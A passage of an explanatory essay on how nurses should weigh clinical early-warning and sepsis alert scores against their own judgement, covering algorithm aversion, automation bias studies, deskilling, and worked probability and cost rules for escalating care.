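Beebe objected to the BioButton as a stroke detector because it measured only late signs. If managers offer a device as protection against a danger and it measures the wrong signs, nurses are right to ignore the absence of an alert. But Beebe's objection covers only strokes. Patients recovering from a bone marrow transplant are also prone to severe infection, and fever and a fast pulse are among its early signs, so the same alert could be useful for detecting infection even if it is irrelevant to stroke.

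A sign that usually matters can also mean little in a particular patient. One nurse in the CONCERN interviews cited a fast pulse after a heart transplant, which is normal for that patient though abnormal by the usual standard. *Clinicians Are Skeptical of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis*, an older survey of staff who had just received a sepsis alert, found that in a third of cases clinicians dismissed the values behind the alert as wrong, usual for the patient or unimportant. Epic's first sepsis model performed worse at hospitals with more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Nurses on specialist wards therefore have more reason than most to doubt a general-purpose score.

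This is the soundest reason for discounting an alert when the nurse can name the fact that explains the alert, as with the transplant. Even then the alert may be right, because a patient with a transplanted heart can also develop sepsis. The reason is much weaker when the nurse only feels that the patient is a special case, since Grove and Meehl found that experts see exceptions too often.

### Reluctance after seeing a system err

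Some distrust goes beyond what a system's record justifies. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named this algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper reporting five experiments. Participants had to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do on their course, and they chose whether their payment would depend on a statistical model's future forecasts or a person's. Before choosing, some watched the model make forecasts, some watched the person, some watched both and some watched neither.

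The model was more accurate than the human forecaster, but participants who had watched it make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat the human. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who had made the same mistake.

These participants were mostly laypeople with no experience of the task, and they had to rely entirely on either the model or the person. A nurse can treat a score as one piece of evidence among several, which seems to soften the reaction. Some clinicians in Schwartz and colleagues' study said that a wrong icon colour didn't put them off because they never relied on the icon alone. Schwartz and colleagues also cite earlier work in which physicians who distrusted a model's output still watched the patient more closely.

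Other features of ward work could strengthen aversion. A nurse sees every false alarm but often can't tell whether a correct alert, like her own early calls, made any difference. People may also judge colleagues more leniently than algorithms. Most Mayo Clinic patients with the highest worry rating did not go to intensive care within a day, yet few physicians would say that their nurses had raised false alarms. This leniency is partly justified, since a nurse can explain her worry and many of those patients did need help on the ward.

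Aversion is a mistake only if the system is accurate enough to justify more weight than it gets. In Dietvorst's experiments the model was more accurate than the participants, so avoiding it cost them money. A nurse who ignored a sepsis model with an AUC of 0.63 wasn't showing the same bias. The experiments are most relevant to hospitals that replace a bad model with a better one, or whose staff remember one dramatic miss by a score that is usually helpful. They make it plausible that nurses in those hospitals keep discounting alerts for too long, but they don't show how many do.

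### What discounting costs

Staff can dislike an alert and still act on it. In the older survey, fewer than half of the nurses and prescribers found the sepsis alert helpful, though nurses liked it better than prescribers did. The alert changed the care of about half the patients, mostly through closer monitoring, basic tests, fluids or antibiotics.

The best evidence that ignoring alerts can harm patients comes from a randomised trial of Epic's first sepsis model, which has its critics. The trial took place in the emergency department of MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. When physicians received the alerts, patients with sepsis got antibiotics sooner and spent fewer days in hospital, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. Epic's director of nursing said patients got antibiotics almost an hour sooner, in Healthcare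 IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*.

The alerts also went to pharmacists. Brook Watts, one of the researchers, told Medical Xpress (2021) that the alerts supported "an integrated team-based response". The benefit may therefore depend on who gets the alert and what they can do about it. A pharmacist can prepare antibiotics at once, but a ward nurse must first persuade someone to prescribe them.

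Researchers have also studied what happens when staff respond to an alert promptly. The best-known studies are of TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), a sepsis tool from Johns Hopkins University. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7% according to the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. In a companion study by Henry and colleagues (2022), prompt confirmation was associated with a first antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner.

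But clinicians chose which alerts to confirm, and they probably confirmed the clearest cases first. This alone could produce a difference in deaths. In the invented example below, 1,000 patients have sepsis and confirming the alert doesn't affect anyone's survival.

| | Clear cases | Unclear cases | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Risk of death | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| Alert confirmed promptly | 480 | 100 | 580 |
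| Deaths among these | 48 | 20 | 68 (11.7%) |
| Alert not confirmed promptly | 120 | 300 | 420 |
| Deaths among these | 12 | 60 | 72 (17.1%) |

Mortality is 5.4 points lower after prompt confirmation, even though confirming the alert saved nobody. The TREWS researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, which should remove some of this distortion. But they could adjust only for what was in the record, which doesn't reliably show how obvious a case looked from the bedside.

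Staff respond fastest to patients who look very ill, and they also treat those patients fastest, with or without an alert. This exaggerates the link between prompt responses and prompt treatment. But the sickest patients are also the most likely to die, so incomplete adjustment for severity could hide part of a real benefit in deaths. Workload can also affect both response and treatment times, since a busy night may cause staff to leave an alert unanswered and to give the antibiotics late.

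The TREWS figures describe confirmations by physicians and other prescribers. In *It Takes Two to Make It Right*, Ayvaci, Mobini and Özer (2025) studied how nurses' earlier responses to sepsis alerts at University Hospitals in Cleveland affect whether physicians carry out the recommended steps of care. If a nurse dismisses the alert, the physician may never hear about the patient, which can delay the whole team's response.

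The same problem of clear and unclear cases arises here, because a nurse who answers at once may be looking at an obviously septic patient whom any physician would treat quickly. Economists often deal with such problems by finding an instrumental variable, in this case something that changes how fast nurses answer but has no other connection with the patient's care. Good instrumental variables are rare on a ward. For example, the number of other patients a nurse has that night would change how fast she answers, but also how soon she can hang the antibiotics.

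## What happens when staff follow a wrong alert

Nurses can also rely too much on alerts. This automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. A nurse makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong alert. For example, a score might flag sepsis in a man whose pulse is fast because he is in pain, and the team might give him fluids that his weak heart can't handle. A nurse makes an error of omission when the lack of an alert leads them not to check a patient who is getting worse.

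A false alert usually leads to an unnecessary bedside check or blood test, and does more harm only if staff go on to treat the patient. If staff overlook a sick patient because there was no alert, the patient can go without help for hours. Staff also have more opportunities to make this second error, because scores flag few patients. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 patient-shifts, the risk was 0.9% for patients without an alert, compared with 2% overall. That difference is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't justify skipping a round.

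### Why people defer to software

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributed the bias to how people divide their attention. A nurse with six patients can't watch them all closely, and relying on a risk score to monitor them frees the nurse for other work. The habit forms because this usually does no harm.

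Deferring also saves effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check. A nurse can repeat a blood pressure reading in a minute but can't recalculate a score with 97 inputs.

People may also presume that the software knows better, though some of what looks like faith in machines is a readiness to accept advice from any source that seems qualified. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an older experiment in which physicians read chest X-rays alongside advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or a radiologist. Wrong advice misled them whichever label it carried.

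Time pressure may lead staff to follow wrong alerts, but the evidence is mixed. When people were rushed, they relied on the system more in some experiments and less in others. A hurried nurse might act on an alert without checking it, or might just as easily ignore it.

Fear of blame differs from the other causes because it can lead a nurse to follow an alert she doesn't believe. If she acts on a wrong alert, she can share the blame with the hospital that installed it, but she may have to answer alone for ignoring a correct one. Hospital rules can add to this pressure, as they did for a Nevada emergency nurse who objected to a sepsis alert. Training nurses to think critically won't help much when they already doubt the alert and follow it anyway.

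### The Ohio State experiment

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, systems engineers at Ohio State University, tested how nursing students and nurses respond to good and bad predictions of deterioration. Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the experiment. In it, 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patients as if monitoring them remotely, and rated their concern about each patient from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they rated their concern high for patients who were heading for an emergency and low for the others.

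Every case came with the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers varied what the AI added:

- nothing
- a predicted percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care
- annotations marking the data that mattered for this patient
- both the prediction and the annotations

AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) reports that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. The university rounds these figures to a gain of 50% to 60% and a loss of over 100%.

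A loss can exceed 100% because of how the researchers measured performance. They calculated how much more concerned participants without AI were about emergency patients than about other patients, and expressed each change in concern as a percentage of that difference. In the invented figures below, participants without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 4 for stable patients, a difference of 3 points.

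| Patient and prediction | Change | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Stable patient, no AI | – | 4.0 |
| Emergency patient, no AI | – | 7.0 |
| Emergency patient, accurate prediction | 60% better (+1.8) | 8.8 |
| Emergency patient, misleading prediction | 100% worse (−3.0) | 4.0 |
| Emergency patient, misleading prediction | 120% worse (−3.6) | 3.4 |

At 100%, participants worry about an emergency patient only as much as they would normally worry about a stable one, and above 100% they worry even less. The reverse happens when a misleading prediction makes a stable patient look like an emergency.

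The loss from the worst predictions was nearly twice the gain from the best. At the midpoint of each range, a system that made only these two kinds of prediction would need to be right about 64% of the time to break even. Real predictions are mostly less extreme, and the researchers chose their cases to include failures, so the experiment can't show how often such losses would occur on an ordinary ward. A system that helps on average could still badly mislead staff about a few patients, so Morey and his colleagues want hospitals to test people and software together.

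Without the AI, participants easily handled some cases that it got wrong, but they got those same cases wrong once they saw its misleading prediction. The researchers' follow-up analysis suggests that participants could not reliably tell good predictions from bad ones, and that they had not consciously handed the decision over to the AI.

Annotations made little difference when participants also saw a prediction, even when the marked data contradicted it. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Clinicians interviewed by Schwartz and colleagues wanted to know what lay behind a score. An explanation may still help a nurse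 who has time to study it, but hospitals can't count on it to expose a wrong prediction.

The experiment provides much less evidence about experienced nurses than about students. Twelve licensed nurses reviewed ten cases each, giving 120 of the 4,620 ratings. That is about 30 per display if the displays were evenly spread, and only some of those ratings came with a misleading prediction. The analysis accounted for clinical experience, but twelve nurses are too few to show whether experts are better at resisting bad predictions. Participants also saw the patients only as data on a screen. A ward nurse who goes to look at the patient can notice clammy skin or a vague answer, which might lead the nurse to doubt a wrong prediction.

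### Whether experience protects

In the studies of wound care, specific skill protects people from wrong advice more reliably than years of service. In *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (2024), Kücking, Hübner and colleagues asked 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany to check photographs of wounds for maceration, the softening of skin that stays wet too long. Participants judged six images unaided and then six with an AI recommendation. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and nobody had warned participants that they might be.

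Participants with certified wound-care training agreed with 29% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 46% for the others. People who had done better on the images they judged without advice were also less likely to follow the wrong recommendations, while those who thought the system more useful were more likely to follow them. Age made no difference. These rates overstate automation bias, because some participants would have misjudged the wounds anyway and no control group judged the same wounds without advice.

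Nurses agreed with 39% of the wrong recommendations and physicians with 38%, a difference that was statistically clear only after adjustment for training and other factors. *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) later analysed 1,338 decisions by 223 physicians and nurses and found no significant effect of profession. This analysis seems to draw on the same experiment. The odds of a correct answer were ten times as high with correct advice as with wrong advice. For example, if half the answers were right with wrong advice, about 91% would be right with correct advice. Longer work experience multiplied the odds by only 1.89 and high unaided skill by only 2.44. The AI had no clear overall benefit or harm, because half of its recommendations were wrong.

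The apparent benefit of work experience is open to doubt. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (Kücking, Hübner and Busch, 2025), 481 health professionals judged 30 wound images without AI. Those with a formal wound-care qualification were right 85% of the time and the others 73%. Once the researchers allowed for qualification and self-confidence, years of work made no difference to accuracy. More confident participants were also more accurate, just as the triage nurses predicted admission well when they felt sure. A nurse with twenty years on general wards may therefore be easier to mislead about a wound than one with three years' experience and a wound-care qualification.

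Two older experiments found that experts resist wrong advice better than others but still follow it. In the chest X-ray study, wrong advice misled radiologists, but less than it misled internal and emergency medicine physicians, who read fewer X-rays. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, gives figures from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms. The first ten suggestions they received were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

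| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with correct suggestions | Rated correctly with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. But *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* points out that less experienced staff can also gain the most when the advice is right. Hiding a score from new nurses to protect them from its errors would therefore withhold it from the people it might help most.

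Physicians did much better in an intensive care simulation. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 physicians in a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a monitor and a chart. For each of six patients with sepsis, the physician chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw what appeared to be an AI recommendation and could revise the doses. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous, so there were 76 unsafe trials.

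Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine were about to carry them out automatically. Including cases where they asked for a senior opinion raises the figure to 92%, leaving about six trials in which they did neither. Junior physicians stopped slightly fewer than senior ones (79% against 83%) but asked for help far more often, so the two groups' combined rates were about equal. Physicians also said they would stop 29% of the safe recommendations.

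The conditions favoured the physicians. The unsafe doses were extreme, the physicians were under no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that the system had never been tested on current patients. They had also chosen their own doses before seeing the advice. They looked at the unsafe recommendations for longer, but did not spend more time on the AI's explanations or go back to the patient's chart. They seem to have recognised a bad dose because it differed from what they expected. A nurse who sees a coloured icon at login, before meeting the patient, has no independent judgement to compare it with.

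An experimenter playing the bedside nurse also tried to change physicians' minds after some unsafe recommendations, and succeeded only 5% of the time. The experimenter was following a script and usually argued for the wrong dose, so this result doesn't mean that physicians ignore nurses.

Experts can also improve on advice that is often poor without rejecting it outright. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians six hard cases in which an AI system did badly. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% when the advice was less prescriptive. The researchers suggest that a firm recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider their own view. Always following the recommendations would have led to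 the best treatment in 31.8% of decisions, but that figure does not show how well these physicians would have done without advice.

The Ohio State participants were mostly students, and they judged unfamiliar patients from data alone, while the physicians in these two studies were making the kind of decisions they make at work. This suggests that an experienced ward nurse would resist a misleading score better than the students did, especially after seeing the patient, though the mammogram results are a reason not to expect a large improvement.

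### Physicians using language models

Several trials have tested physicians who consult language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked on written diagnostic cases. Those who could use the model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Many physicians must therefore have failed to use good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias.

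Later trials found larger benefits. In a trial with 92 physicians, reported in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, those using GPT-4 made better treatment decisions but took longer. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested 70 clinicians, some of whom got the AI's opinion before forming their own and others afterwards. According to *AI Consilium*, both groups did better than clinicians using ordinary resources, but clinicians working with the AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

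Those trials used the model's advice unaltered. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan, run from June to August 2025, in which researchers planted errors in ChatGPT's advice to measure the harm from wrong advice. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT if they wished. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, and the group whose advice contained serious errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, despite their training and their freedom to ignore the advice.

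*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up trial that tests a remedy. It randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to evaluate six cases with or without a nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without forcing them. According to the trial's registry entry from Lahore University of Management Sciences, the nudge tells physicians how accurate the model usually is and adds a coloured signal of confidence for each case.

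Hospitals could easily apply the same idea to alerts, for example by telling nurses that about one alert in six from a particular score is right. Showing a confidence level for each patient's score is riskier, because it would help only if the level is lower when the score is wrong. If the score is wrong because nobody has charted the patient's clammy skin, nothing in the data would lower the confidence level, and displaying it would make the wrong prediction more persuasive.

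The results for physicians don't apply directly to nurses. The physicians were diagnosing written cases, whereas a nurse can go to the bedside for new evidence. A language model also gives a fluent argument for its answer, while most ward alerts give a number or a colour. Still, a short course on AI probably doesn't make nurses immune to wrong advice either, and combining a nurse with software probably doesn't guarantee a better decision than either would make alone. The trials will become more relevant to nurses if hospitals start using language models to write explanations for alerts.

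### A formula for the errors

Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, tries to calculate how accurate an AI system must be before nurses can safely use it. The model starts from a simple formula:

Error = reliance × (1 − accuracy)

Reliance is the probability that the nurse follows the AI. It rises with the AI's accuracy (A) and the complexity of the task (C, from 0 to 1), and generally falls with the nurse's experience (E, in years divided by 10):

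Reliance = 0.471 + 0.201A − 0.20E + 0.20C + 0.10AE + 0.10AC

For a new nurse (E = 0) on a complex task (C = 1) with an AI that is right 70% of the time (A = 0.7):

Reliance = 0.471 + 0.141 + 0.20 + 0.07 = 0.882

Error = 0.882 × 0.3 = 0.265

The nurse would make the wrong decision about one time in four, or 23% of the time with ten years' experience. To keep a new nurse's error rate on complex tasks below 10%, the AI would have to be right at least 89.4% of the time.

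Hospitals should not use these thresholds as standards. Tajima calls them illustrative. Tajima estimated the first two numbers in the reliance formula from three experiments in which 3,502 laypeople on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website used a computer model to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. Tajima chose the other four, including the effect of experience, on theoretical grounds.

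The basic formula also assumes that a nurse who rejects the AI's advice is always right. Tajima offers a second version that adds the nurse's own errors:

Error = reliance × (1 − accuracy) + (1 − reliance) × (1 − nurse's accuracy)

If the new nurse is right 80% of the time alone, the error rises from 26.5% to 28.8%. Both versions assume the nurse is equally likely to follow good and bad advice. In the intensive care simulation, physicians stopped far more unsafe recommendations than safe ones, so the formula could exaggerate the danger where mistakes are easy to recognise. Tajima tests this and finds that the AI does not need to be nearly as accurate if nurses catch many of its errors.

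More fundamentally, the model relies on a single accuracy figure, which is a poor measure when deterioration is rare. The hypothetical score in the earlier table produced many false alerts and missed cases, yet its accuracy was 89.4%, exactly Tajima's threshold for a new nurse on complex tasks.

In Tajima's model, a more accurate AI always means fewer errors, because reliance grows only slowly with accuracy. But the model covers a single decision and assumes the nurse's skill stays the same.

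### Losing skill, or never gaining it

Skills may decline when people practise them less. *When AI Leads to Skill Decay*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes work by three of the school's professors, who see the greatest danger in AI that is generally reliable but inconsistent. People stop practising because the AI usually works, and then need their skills when it fails.

The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. In examinations done without AI, physicians found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients after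 it. Each of the 19 physicians had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A fall of six percentage points in a few months is worrying, but the study did not randomise patients to the two periods, and the confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled after the centres introduced AI, so tiredness or haste could explain some of the fall. Physicians may also have searched less carefully because they had become used to a prompt, and they could reverse that habit more easily than a loss of skill.

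Nurses' work differs from colonoscopy in ways that could make the loss smaller. In colonoscopy, the AI marks growths on the same image the physician searches, so it can replace the physician's search. An early warning score doesn't replace watching a patient's face or listening to their answers, which nurses still do as they wash, move and talk to patients. The risk is greater if a hospital checks patients with low scores less often, because nurses would then see fewer patients early in their decline.

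New nurses face a different risk, since they may never develop their own judgement. Crowston, a researcher who studies software developers, said in Scientific American that people who use generative AI can perform well by "borrowing skills from the AI" without developing them. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainee physicians who use a model just to get answers may not learn to reason through a diagnosis, although much of its support comes from opinion papers and surveys. *Artificial intelligence in nursing*, a review of attitudes, cites interviews with 13 nursing students who worried that relying on generative tools could erode their critical thinking. The students were talking mainly about academic work rather than ward alerts, and their worries do not show that their critical thinking had declined.

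Still, the risk fits Kahneman and Klein's view that intuition depends on feedback. A new nurse who checks the icon before seeing the patient may never form her own expectation for feedback to correct. Militello suggested that two years are enough to learn to recognize a pattern such as bowel disease in newborns. If so, the habits a nurse forms in those years could matter a great deal.

Alerts could also help new nurses learn what early deterioration looks like, by sending them to patients whose decline they would have missed. They would probably learn more if they judged each patient before looking at the score. Nurses who never learn to judge patients themselves will also be more easily misled by wrong alerts, since in the wound studies the people who had done best without the AI were the least likely to follow its mistakes.

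## Which judgement should prevail when nurse and score disagree

When a nurse and a risk score disagree about escalation, a hospital can estimate the patient's risk of deterioration from both judgements, then weigh that risk against the effort of checking the patient. This is better than always trusting the nurse or always trusting the score, because nurses ignore some correct alerts and follow some wrong ones.

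### Combining an alert with a nurse's worry

In the invented table of 1,000 patient-shifts, the score flagged 12 of the 20 patients who deteriorated and 98 of the 980 who stayed stable. Suppose a nurse also judges each patient, and she worries about half of those who deteriorate (a sensitivity of 50%) and 5% of those who stay stable (a specificity of 95%).

Suppose too that her worry is independent of the score, given the outcome, so that among both patients who deteriorate and patients who stay stable, she is as likely to worry about one the score flagged as about one it did not. The fractions below are averages over many such groups of 1,000.

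| | Deteriorated | Stayed stable | Risk of deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert and worry | 6 | 4.9 | 55% |
| Worry, no alert | 4 | 44.1 | 8.3% |
| Alert, no worry | 6 | 93.1 | 6.1% |
| Neither | 4 | 837.9 | 0.5% |

When nurse and score disagree, the patient's risk is three to four times the 2% average, whether the nurse is worried and the score is low or the reverse.

The reason is clearer in odds, the number of patients who deteriorate divided by the number who don't. The odds start at 20 ÷ 980, or about 0.02. A positive signal multiplies them by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which is 6 for an alert and 10 for worry. The absence of a signal multiplies them by (1 − sensitivity) ÷ specificity, which is 0.44 for no alert and 0.53 for no worry. A nurse's lack of worry is weak evidence that a patient is safe, because she misses half of all deteriorations. It only about halves the odds,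 after an alert has raised them sixfold.

### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing a patient who is getting worse brings some benefit, B, and reviewing a stable patient has some cost, C, mostly in staff time. If the patient's risk is p, a review is worthwhile on average when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

If r is the benefit divided by the cost (B ÷ C), this becomes:

p > 1 ÷ (1 + r)

A hospital with r = 19 would accept up to 19 needless reviews to reach one deteriorating patient.

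| | r = 19 | r = 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk above which to review | 5% | 7.1% |
| What justifies a review | Worry or an alert | Worry |
| Reviews per 1,000 patient-shifts | 158 | 59 |
| Deteriorating patients reviewed | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

A 25-bed ward with two shifts a day has 1,000 patient-shifts every 20 days, so these policies mean about eight and three reviews a day, respectively. At r = 13, the decision to review a patient never depends on an alert, though staff can still use alerts to see which worries are most urgent. At either value of r, a nurse's worry justifies a review even when the score is low.

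The value of r depends on the kind of review. C is tiny and r is large if the bedside nurse spends two minutes looking at the patient, but C is much greater if an emergency team has to leave another sick patient. For patients with neither signal, a review is justified only if r exceeds about 209, which limits it to checks that take very little time or effort, such as a routine round of vital signs.

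### When nurse and score use the same vital signs

It is generous to assume that the nurse's worry and the score are independent, because she counts the breaths that go into the score, and a rate of 26 will both worry her and raise the total. In the second column below, the nurse and the score are each as accurate as before but agree more often. The nurse worries about 9 of the 12 deteriorating patients whom the score flagged and only 1 of the 8 it missed. Among stable patients, she worries about 29 of the 98 with an alert and 20 of the 882 without one.

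| Risk of deterioration | Independent | Overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and worry | 55% | 24% |
| Worry, no alert | 8.3% | 4.8% |
| Alert, no worry | 6.1% | 4.2% |
| Neither | 0.5% | 0.8% |

At r = 19, neither signal now justifies a review by itself. Agreement between nurse and score is also much less convincing, because both are based partly on the same evidence.

Overlap between nurse and score doesn't always make an alarm from just one of them less informative. If their false alarms overlap but they detect deteriorating patients independently, the patient's risk when only the nurse is worried rises to 17%. The rule therefore depends heavily on how often nurses catch deteriorating patients the score misses.

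In the Dutch surgical studies, adding nurses' worry to an early warning score made it more accurate, which suggests that nurses catch some cases the score misses. Real wards probably fall between the two columns.

The overlap is likely to be greater with CONCERN, which infers nurses' worry from their charting. Its red icon and the nurse's own worry may be one opinion counted twice. The same is true if the nurse started to worry only after she saw the alert.

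### Facts the score lacks

Sometimes a nurse knows a fact that should outweigh the score, like the broken leg in Meehl's example. However, Grove and Meehl warned that experts identify such exceptions too often.

The cost rule makes that warning much more serious when a nurse wants to dismiss an alert because of something she knows, since a mistake can leave a sick patient without help. At r = 19, the fact she knows must lower the patient's risk from 10.9%, the average after an alert, to below 5%. A transplanted heart explains a fast pulse but doesn't make sepsis less likely, so it may not be enough to justify dismissing the alert.

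A nurse who requests a review despite a low score needs to be right only one time in 20 for the benefits to offset the unnecessary reviews. Requesting too many will waste some of her colleagues' time, but each mistake does far less harm than wrongly dismissing an alert. A nurse should therefore have to state the fact that justifies dismissing an alert, but unexplained worry can be enough to request a review.

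### A test for what clinicians add

Clinicians can know something useful that a score lacks even if they are less accurate overall. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a statistical test for such knowledge. It starts from the assumption that clinicians add nothing:

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

Here X stands for the score's inputs, Ŷ for the clinician's decision and Y for the outcome. The formula means that once X is known, the decision gives no further information about the outcome. The test checks this assumption in four steps:

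1. Pair patients whose inputs are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Count how many of the clinicians' decisions turned out to be wrong.
3. Toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the two patients' decisions, then count the errors again.
4. Repeat the swapping many times.

If the clinicians had no information beyond the inputs, swapping their decisions should change the error rate little. If the real decisions have fewer errors than almost all the shuffled versions, the clinicians were probably using other information.

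The researchers applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. They compared physicians' decisions about whether to admit each patient with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts, including haemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient has fainted. A patient counted as needing admission if they had an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to return within 30 days. About 42% met this definition.

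| Who decides | Admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

On these figures, the score looks at least as good as the physicians' judgement. With a cut-off of 1, it identifies almost as many of the patients who need admission and selects fewer of those who don't.

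But the physicians passed the test easily. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the decisions would have made the results worse in 42 pairs and better in 2. It would have made no difference in the other 956, because both patients had the same decision or the same outcome. If the physicians had known nothing extra, a result this lopsided would be about as likely as getting at least 42 heads in 44 coin tosses. They may have known, for example, whether a patient took blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. Blood thinners aren't included in the score and may not be listed in the patient's record.

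The test detects extra knowledge but doesn't measure how useful it is, and only 44 of the 1,000 pairs could provide any evidence. The physicians' decisions may also have influenced the outcomes. A patient sent home can't have an urgent procedure that night, so the decision looks correct unless the patient dies or comes back. Alur and colleagues point out that other specialists usually decided on the procedures, which reduces this problem, but the effect could still account for some of the 42 pairs. Physicians would probably also add less to a model with 97 inputs than to a score with nine.

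A hospital could run the same test on nurses' worry. Few patients match on all 97 inputs, but the hospital could instead compare patients with the same risk score to see whether worry adds anything to that score. If the nurses' worry led to care that prevented deterioration, the result would make their worry look less predictive than it was.

### Why pairing people with AI often disappoints

Extra knowledge improves decisions only if people and software combine their judgements well. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone, by a modest 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI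 was better. It also did worse at making decisions than at creating content such as text.

Later work with clinicians fits this pattern. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians using a language model did not clearly outperform the model alone. Adding the triage nurse's vote to the Mount Sinai model did not clearly improve on that model alone either.

These results are a poor guide to the rule above, though, because in nearly all the pooled experiments a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. That person had to know when to defer, which the participants in the Ohio State experiment could not reliably do. Under a rule that lets either the nurse's concern or the score start a review, the nurse doesn't have to decide whether the score is right. She records her own judgement, ideally before she sees the score, and someone checks the patient if either gives cause for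 concern. This leads to extra reviews, and the reviewer still has to make a decision, but with new evidence from the bedside.

### Escalation rules already lean towards the call

Existing rules for escalation mostly follow this logic. Under NEWS2, a nurse may do more than the score requires but not less. The bowel-surgery patient's nurse could have called about her at 2 pm, but had to call at 6 pm, even if the patient looked well. The Royal College of Physicians says that if any single measurement scores 3, the nurse must also tell the medical team, who decide whether to escalate. The College acknowledges in later guidance that hospitals' procedures for high scores vary.

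Rapid response teams accept worry as a reason to call, whatever the patient's vital signs. England is applying the same principle to children in emergency departments. LBC's *NHS A&Es roll out 'early warning system'* reports that these departments are introducing a national children's score this winter, and that concerns from staff or parents can trigger immediate escalation even when the score is low.

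The evidence on calls prompted by worry is encouraging but limited. In *Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry*, more than half of the calls about patients with normal vital signs were necessary, so calling would be worthwhile even if a correct call did only as much good as a needless one did harm (r = 1). But nurses called about only a tenth of their worries, probably the most serious ones. If they had called about all 605 worries and found no further patients who needed help, only about 5% of the calls would have been necessary, which is roughly the break-even point if a correct call does 19 times as much good as a needless one does harm (r = 19).

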